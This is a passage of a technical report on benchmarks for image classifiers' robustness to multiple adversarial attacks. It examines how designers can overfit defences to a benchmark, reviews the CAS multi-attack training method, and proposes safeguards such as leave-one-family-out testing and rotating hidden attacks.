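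A more direct test would be to train five or six of the ranked methods on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, run the same nine attack types at a few strengths, and compare the resulting ranking with the one on CIFAR-10. This would take much less compute than a full ImageNet leaderboard. If MNG still beat AVG and MAX training when all three used the same network and data, its CIFAR-10 rank would be much more trustworthy.

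## Defences that fit the benchmark's attacks, and how to guard against it

A model can score well on MultiRobustBench and still do no better than competing models against an attack that nobody has published yet. This can happen without cheating, because the attacks and test images are public and ordinary training and tuning decisions can fit a model to them. A score can overstate robustness for four reasons, each with its own test.

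| What happened | What the score overstates | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The designer trained on the suite's attacks | robustness to unforeseen attacks | run attack types that are unlike those in training |
| The designer tuned the model, or chose which saved copy to submit, by its score | how good the method is | repeat the training, then test on new pictures and attacks |
| The suite's attacks fail on this model | robustness to the suite's own attack types | run a different search of the same type and strength |
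| Many designers used the same test pictures | accuracy on new pictures | run the same attacks on new pictures |

### Training on the attacks in the test

If a designer trains on the attacks that make up the test, the score can rise while robustness to everything else falls.

Kang and colleagues found this with L∞ noise on their 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their full results also include models trained on L2 noise. The mUAR column covers six attacks that none of these models trained on.

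| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, strength 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, strength 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2, strength 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, strength 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

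As the L∞ training strength rises from 4 to 32, the score on L∞ noise climbs from 72.1 to 88.1 and mUAR drops from 42.3 to 31.8. The drop in mUAR seems to come from fitting L∞ noise in particular, rather than from the 13-point fall in clean accuracy over the same range. Clean accuracy falls even further in the L2 series, by 16 points, but mUAR rises by more than 10.

Training on the six test attacks could raise the score a great deal. The best mUAR that Kang and colleagues report without such training is 50.9, while the best score on each single attack is above 80 and often above 90. But training one model on several attacks doesn't necessarily combine these gains. A model trained on Elastic, the smooth warping attack, at strength 8 scored 91 against it, while a model trained on both that attack and L∞ noise at strength 16 scored only 43 against Elastic.

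### A case: Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, train a model on 21 attacks and compare it with entries on MultiRobustBench. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), starts from a model that already resists one kind of noise and trains it for ten more epochs. Running all 21 attacks at every training step would be slow, so CAS picks one attack each time:

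1. It estimates a reward for each attack. The reward is higher if the model's error on that attack has recently been falling, and if training on it seems to have reduced the error on other attacks.
2. It gives each attack a selection score, exp(α × reward) + √(2 ln *N* / *n*). Here *N* is the number of steps so far, *n* is how often CAS has picked this attack, and α sets how much the reward matters.
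3. It multiplies each score by a weight that the designer has set for that attack, and picks an attack at random in proportion to the results.
4. It trains the model on a mixture of attacked and clean pictures, then updates its records.

The square-root term raises the selection scores of rarely used attacks, so CAS keeps picking them. After 1,000 steps, an attack with zero reward has a selection score of 1.83 if CAS has picked it 20 times and 1.37 if it has picked it 100 times.

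On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of CAS raised the model's weighted average accuracy over the 21 attacks from 33.5% to 51.8%. AVG training, which runs every attack at every step, reached 51.5% but took about 20 times as long. Choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities reached 51.4% in about the same time as CAS. The 0.4-point gap between CAS and random choice is about the size of the variation between training runs, so the evidence that CAS chooses attacks better than chance is weak on this dataset.

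All of this is a fair test of robustness to a known list of attacks, because the designers state the list and the rival methods train on it too. The comparison on MultiRobustBench is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark on their own models and took their rivals' results from the official leaderboard.

| Network | Leaderboard entry | Entry trained on | Entry's average CR | CAS |
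|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | no attacks | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreActResNet-18 | E-AT | pixel noise | 52.17 | 51.89 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MNG | pixel noise | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | PAT | a perceptual attack | 58.49 | 57.17 |

CAS leads only on ResNet-18, where it scores 3.13 points more than manifold regularisation, which trained on no attacks. CAS trained on 21, including L1, L2 and L∞ noise, Elastic, a JPEG attack and PPGD, one of the two searches in the benchmark's perceptual test. Of the nine ranked types, only StAdv and ReColor have no close match among those 21, and even they partly resemble training attacks, since Elastic also warps the picture and another attack shifts its hue and saturation. The lead therefore doesn't show that CAS copes better with unforeseen attacks than manifold regularisation.

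The results also don't show that training on the suite's attacks wins the benchmark. CAS trained on more of them than any of its four rivals but still ranked behind three. This may be partly because it spent much of its ten epochs on attacks that MultiRobustBench doesn't rank, such as wood grain and snow. Wang and colleagues claim only that the method works across different networks and attack strengths, and that it often needs less computation. On WideResNet-28-10, they list 52.4 petaFLOPs for CAS and 621 for MNG, but don't say whether the CAS figure includes training the starting model.

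All eight core attacks in the revised CIFAR-10-UA are among the 21, so a CAS model's score there would measure how well it had learned those attacks rather than its robustness to unforeseen ones.

#### Moving robustness from one attack to another

Wang and colleagues also varied the training weight on the three kinds of pixel noise on CIFAR-10, as in the ImageNet result above, keeping the weight on each of the other 18 attacks at 1. The last column is the unweighted average over all 21 attacks, calculated from the two columns of accuracies.

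| Weight on each noise attack | Accuracy on noise | Accuracy on the other 18 | Average reported in the paper | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.37% | 52.96% | 52.59% | 52.59% |
| 3 | 52.57% | 52.52% | 52.54% | 52.53% |
| 6 | 52.91% | 50.67% | 51.79% | 50.99% |
| 12 | 53.18% | 49.19% | 51.95% | 49.76% |

Raising the training weight on noise from 1 to 12 increases accuracy on noise by 2.8 points and lowers it on the other attacks by 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy stays stable, but their average gives noise the same extra weight as in training. With every attack counted equally, accuracy falls by 2.8 points, a loss that a benchmark with fixed weights would have shown.

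### When training on the test attacks is legitimate

Someone who runs an upload filter and knows which three attacks people use against it should train the filter on all three and test it on the same three. For this purpose, a model that had not been trained on those attacks would have no special merit.

The same result becomes misleading when a reader takes it as evidence about unforeseen attacks. How much evidence it gives depends on how close the test attack is to the training attacks:

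- **Same type, no stronger than in training.** The test measures how well the model learned a known attack.
- **Same type, but stronger.** The test shows whether protection extends to greater strengths. Most of MultiRobustBench's noise settings are of this kind for models trained on noise.
- **A related type.** A model trained on L∞ JPEG has a head start against L1 JPEG, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.
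- **A type with no relative in training or tuning.** Only this tests robustness to unforeseen attacks.

A designer can report results of all four kinds, as long as readers can tell them apart.

### Tuning the model by its score

A designer can fit a defence to a benchmark without training on any of its attacks, by training several versions of a model, running the benchmark on each and submitting the best one. If the benchmark includes StAdv, for example, the designer has used StAdv to choose the model even though no version was trained on it.

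In the formal framework behind MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues define a learner's known attacks as those whose information it uses to select a model. That definition would include attacks used only for tuning, but the "% Attacks Seen" column on their site counts only attacks used in training.

In the table of weights, the best training weight depends on how much of the benchmark's score comes from noise. A weight of 1 does best if all 21 attacks count equally, a weight of 3 does best (52.5%) if half of the score comes from noise, and a weight of 12 does best if the whole score comes from noise. A designer who tries all four weights will find the one that suits the benchmark, whether or not real attackers use noise that often.

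Designers can also benefit from luck when they tune a defence. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, CAS's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. If a designer trained 20 copies and submitted the best, its accuracy would be about 0.65 points above the method's average. Dividing by a reference accuracy of 50% would turn that into 1.3 points of competitiveness ratio, more than half of the gap between first and second place on the average board. Even if the chosen copy were a slightly better model, the method would be no better.

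Small choices of this sort are common in published work. Dai and colleagues chose saved copies of their reference models by accuracy on the test images. Wang and colleagues describe no separate set of images for tuning, and they use an α of 10, which has the highest average accuracy in their CIFAR-10 results. The average accuracies for α values of 1, 5, 10 and 20 are all within 0.3 points of one another, so this choice makes little difference. But a reader can't tell how many other choices the designers made in the same way.

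The usual sign of overfitting to a benchmark is a result that shrinks when someone repeats the training with a new random starting point or tests on new pictures. A designer can easily guard against this by setting aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures for tuning. The revised CIFAR-10-UA does something similar for attacks, reserving eleven of its nineteen attacks for development.

### Models on which these particular attacks fail

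A model may also get a high score because the benchmark's searches miss its errors, often as a result of gradient masking. This is a more serious problem than training on the suite's attacks, because it makes the score wrong even for the attack types the suite covers.

Designers can fit a defence to the benchmark's attacks without intending to deceive anyone. A change to a network can raise the score by making the model more robust, or only by making adversarial examples harder for the attacks to find. A designer who tries 50 changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some of both kinds.

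The model by Xiao and colleagues, the network with a built-in differential equation and MeanSparse are well-documented cases on RobustBench of models that scored lower under another attack than under AutoAttack. The original paper overstated the robustness of the model by Xiao and colleagues, but the AutoAttack evaluation had already corrected most of that.

A defence may be breakable even if its designers tried to break it and failed. Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who examined recently published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. New attacks still broke many of these defences. Designers may stop looking too early because they want the defence to work, or they may lack the experience to find the right attack.

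The standard attacks seem to estimate the robustness of models with ordinary adversarial training fairly accurately. Croce and colleagues mention a well-known CIFAR-10 model that many researchers have attacked. The best attack lowered its accuracy only 0.03 points further than the second best, which lowered it 0.04 points further than the third. They warn that attacks may be overfitted to the few models commonly used to test them, so this close agreement may not hold for other models. The two large corrections on the current leaderboard both involve networks with an unusual added component, and such entries deserve the most suspicion.

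This evidence comes from pixel noise, where researchers have spent years improving the attacks. MultiRobustBench tests StAdv and ReColor with one gradient-based search each, so a model can score well by resisting only that search. An evaluator could check this by running a second, unrelated search for warps of the same size, such as one that tries random changes to the flow field and keeps those that help. If accuracy fell from 40% to 38%, the original result would be about right, but if it fell to 15%, the original score would have mainly reflected the weakness of the first search.

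### One test set, used by everyone

CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures have been public for many years, and researchers have compared thousands of models on them. Even if each designer follows good practice, the field tends to keep ideas that do well on these pictures and drop the others. Some of the ideas it keeps may have done well by luck.

The possible effect of luck is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose that many models all have a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the best result will be too high by about this much:

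| Number of equally good models | Expected excess of the best result |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Going from 100 models to 1,000 adds only a third of a point. The real excess is probably smaller, because models tend to fail on the same pictures, so their errors are not independent. It could be larger if designers use each result to decide what to try next.

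The best evidence on whether designers have overfitted to CIFAR-10's test pictures is reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new pictures, but models that did better on the old pictures had an even larger advantage on the new ones. If designers had overfitted to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost much of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old ones was not the main cause of the drop.

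Their study measured accuracy without an attacker, but the pattern seems to hold for robust accuracy too. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on RobustBench models using the new pictures and other variants of CIFAR-10, and found that robust accuracy on these sets had a clear positive correlation with robust accuracy on the original. The new set has only about 2,000 pictures, so the margin of error is about ±2 points at 50% accuracy. That is precise enough to detect a large decline, but not to rank two neighbouring models.

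These findings do not show that reusing the same attacks is harmless. The benchmark has only nine attack types, chosen by hand, and designers may train on them, whereas the test pictures are roughly a random sample of the pictures the benchmark is about, and designers don't train on those. A model can therefore pass a test with new pictures and still fail against a new kind of attack. Of the four problems, the reuse of test pictures looks the least urgent for these leaderboards.

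### Safeguards that the organisers could add now

#### Disclosure

Asking designers which attacks they used takes almost no effort. MultiRobustBench already lists the training attacks, and could also list the attacks used in tuning, the number of versions tried and the images used to choose among them. It would have to rely on designers' honesty, though others could check some of the answers against the training code. Disclosure wouldn't correct a score, but readers would know what kind of test the score came from.

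#### Separate scores for seen and unseen attacks

MultiRobustBench's chart of scores on seen and unseen attacks is useful for studying one model but can mislead when used to compare models, because the unseen attacks differ from model to model.

Suppose two models have the same accuracies: 50% on L2 noise, 45% on L∞ noise, 40% on L1 noise, 20% on warping and 30% on recolouring. One was trained only on L∞ noise, so its unseen average is (50 + 40 + 20 + 30) / 4 = 35%. The other was trained on all three kinds of noise, so its unseen average is (20 + 30) / 2 = 25%. The first seems 10 points better at handling unforeseen attacks, although both models have the same accuracy on every attack.

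A fairer score would use only attacks that neither model trained on, which here gives 25% for both. None of the first sixteen models on MultiRobustBench trained on StAdv, ReColor, Elastic or either JPEG attack. These five types provide 100 unseen conditions, which readers can already select on the site. But this shared set shrinks whenever a new entry trains on more of these types. If an entry like CAS joined the board, only StAdv, ReColor and one JPEG attack would be left, and that JPEG attack would be closely related to one used in training. The organisers might do better to reserve a few types for testing and mark any entry that trained on them.

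#### Outside attacks on the entries

Only a person who studies a defence can design an attack for it, so adaptive evaluation can't be fully automatic. RobustBench accepts such evaluations from anyone. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier site, RobustML, that ran no standard attack and relied on outside evaluations. People submitted evaluations too rarely, and the site stopped giving a full picture of the field. Outside evaluations therefore work better alongside a standard attack than in place of one.

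New attacks can distort the ranking, because people have more reason to attack the model in first place than the one in fifteenth. The leader's reported accuracy may therefore be closer to the truth than its rivals'. When a new attack lowers one entry's accuracy, the organisers should also run it on the entries ranked nearby.

### Leaving out a family of attacks

A designer who trains on several attacks can still test how well the method handles unfamiliar ones, by leaving out one family at a time:

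1. Sort the attacks into families, such as noise, warping, recolouring and perceptual attacks.
2. Train a model on every family except one, and use no attack from that family in tuning.
3. Test the model on the family left out.
4. Repeat for each family, and average the results.

The table applies the check to two invented methods, F and G. All figures are accuracies.

| Family tested | F, trained on all | F, family left out | G, trained on all | G, family left out |
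|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 30% | 46% | 38% |
| Warping | 48% | 12% | 42% | 26% |
| Recolouring | 66% | 40% | 62% | 52% |
| Perceptual | 36% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **27%** | **46%** | **37%** |

F leads G by 4 points when all the attacks are available in training, and the ordinary leaderboard score would show only this lead. On attack families left out of training, F trails by 10 points, keeping just over half of its accuracy while G keeps about 80%. F is therefore the better choice against a known list of attacks, but someone worried about new ones should choose G.

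Designers should leave the whole family of attacks out of training. If F's designer left out StAdv but kept Elastic, F might reach 35% on StAdv rather than 12%, and the method would seem to handle a new attack when it had been trained on a similar one. The choice of families is open to dispute, as it is when weighting the score, so a second grouping is worth trying. An L2-trained model would be a useful baseline, because a complicated method should at least beat simple training on noise.

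The extra training time depends on the method. A CAS training run took about 40 minutes on average in Wang and colleagues' tests, so four extra runs would take less than three hours. An AVG run with 21 attacks took about 13 hours, so four more would take up to 52 hours. Testing adds to this time, but each extra model needs testing only on the attack family left out of its training.

The main drawback is that organisers can't run this check on a finished model. Either the designer has to run it, or the organisers need the code to retrain the method themselves. The check therefore evaluates the method rather than the particular model on the leaderboard.

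Wang and colleagues came close to this check when they added their 18 other attacks to CAS's training in groups of three and tracked accuracy on every group. Accuracy on the group with Glitch and Kaleidoscope, and on the group with Prison and Whirlpool, clearly improved only once those attacks were added to training. Accuracy on snow, Gabor and JPEG hardly depended on which other attacks were included. Protection carried over to some families of attacks but not to others, which an average over all 21 attacks can't show.

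### Keeping something hidden

#### Secret and rotating attacks

The organisers could develop a few attacks privately, run them on submitted models and publish only the results, so that designers couldn't train on those attacks. RobustBench already asks designers to share their models, so this would fit its procedure.

Keeping an attack secret has considerable drawbacks. Outsiders couldn't check whether the attack was strong, fair or correctly programmed, and a weak attack can lead to defences being ranked in the wrong order. The organisers and their colleagues would have an advantage if they entered their own defences. Secrecy also weakens over time, because designers learn something about the hidden attack from each published result.

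The organisers could solve part of this by keeping an attack secret for a year, then publishing it with all its results and replacing it with a new one. Everyone could then check the old results, but somebody would have to invent a good attack every year. Scores from different years wouldn't be comparable unless the organisers also ran each new attack on the old models.

A contest with a deadline is a simpler safeguard, because designers must submit their defences before they learn the attacks. Croce and colleagues note that two such contests, held at a machine-learning conference in 2017 and 2018, could capture only the best defences of the time.

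#### Limited feedback

Another approach is to tell designers less about their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule for machine-learning contests with a hidden test set. The board shows each participant's best score and changes it only when a new entry beats it by a set margin. With a margin of 0.5 and a best score of 67.5, an entry scoring 67.9 would leave the board at 67.5, while one scoring 68.2 would raise it to 68.0, because new scores are rounded to the nearest 0.5. Participants therefore learn nothing from small differences, which are often luck. Blum and Hardt prove that the best score on such a board stays close to its true value even after a very large number of entries.

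The Ladder rule would do little for the present leaderboards, because anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test pictures, run the published attacks and see the exact score before submitting. It would become useful only if the organisers hid either the pictures or the attacks. It would also withhold the detailed accuracies, which are the most useful thing these sites publish. That is a lot to lose for a small benefit, since reuse of the test pictures seems to have done little harm.

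### Suites that grow

When Dai and colleagues add a new attack to MultiRobustBench, the designers of the models already on the board couldn't have prepared for it. The first results for that attack are therefore especially informative about how well defences work against unforeseen attacks.

Each addition takes a lot of computation, however. A new type at 20 strengths requires 60 reference networks, three for each strength, and up to 50,000 attacks per model even with binary search, or up to 800,000 for sixteen models. The organisers could reduce the computation by using fewer strengths and by scoring the new type with raw accuracy at first. They should also number the editions of the suite, so that readers don't compare a score of 67.76 on one edition with 65 on a harder one.

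A new attack also soon stops being unforeseen. A model submitted a year later may have been trained on it, in which case its score is not comparable with the older models' first results. Listing each model's submission date and each attack's publication date would let readers see which models were submitted before the attack was published.

#### Scoring how well a defence adapts

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues suggest treating this sequence of new attacks and new training as the problem to solve, which they call continual adaptive robustness. Attackers' knowledge only grows over time, and the defender learns how each new attack works and updates the model. In a harder version, called adversarial resilience, the defender sees only attacked pictures and not the method that produced them.

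Their definition of resilience sets four requirements when a new attack appears:

- The model's error on older attacks stays below a limit, δ_k.
- Its error with the new attack included stays below a looser limit, δ_u, before any update.
- Within a set time, Δt, an updated model brings the error with the new attack included down to δ_k.
- Its error on untouched pictures stays below a third limit, δ_c, throughout.

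For example, the limits might be 50% for δ_k, 75% for δ_u and 15% for δ_c, with one day for the update. A defence has 45% error on the known attacks and 12% on clean pictures. A new warping attack appears, and including it raises the error to 70%. After a day of further training, that error falls to 48% and clean error rises to 14%. The defence meets all four requirements. It would have failed if the update had taken three days or had raised the clean error to 20%.

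A benchmark built this way would release attacks one at a time and measure each defence before and after a fixed amount of extra training. Designers would be expected to train on the suite's attacks once they were public, and the score would measure how much robustness to earlier attacks their defences lost as a result. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* already tests methods in roughly this way.

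This would suit a company that can update its model, but not someone who has to install a classifier and leave it alone. It would also require working training code for every entry, and the results would depend on how much computation the rules allowed. Checking the requirement on error before any update would still take attacks that the designers hadn't seen, and each new attack can be used for this only once per defence.
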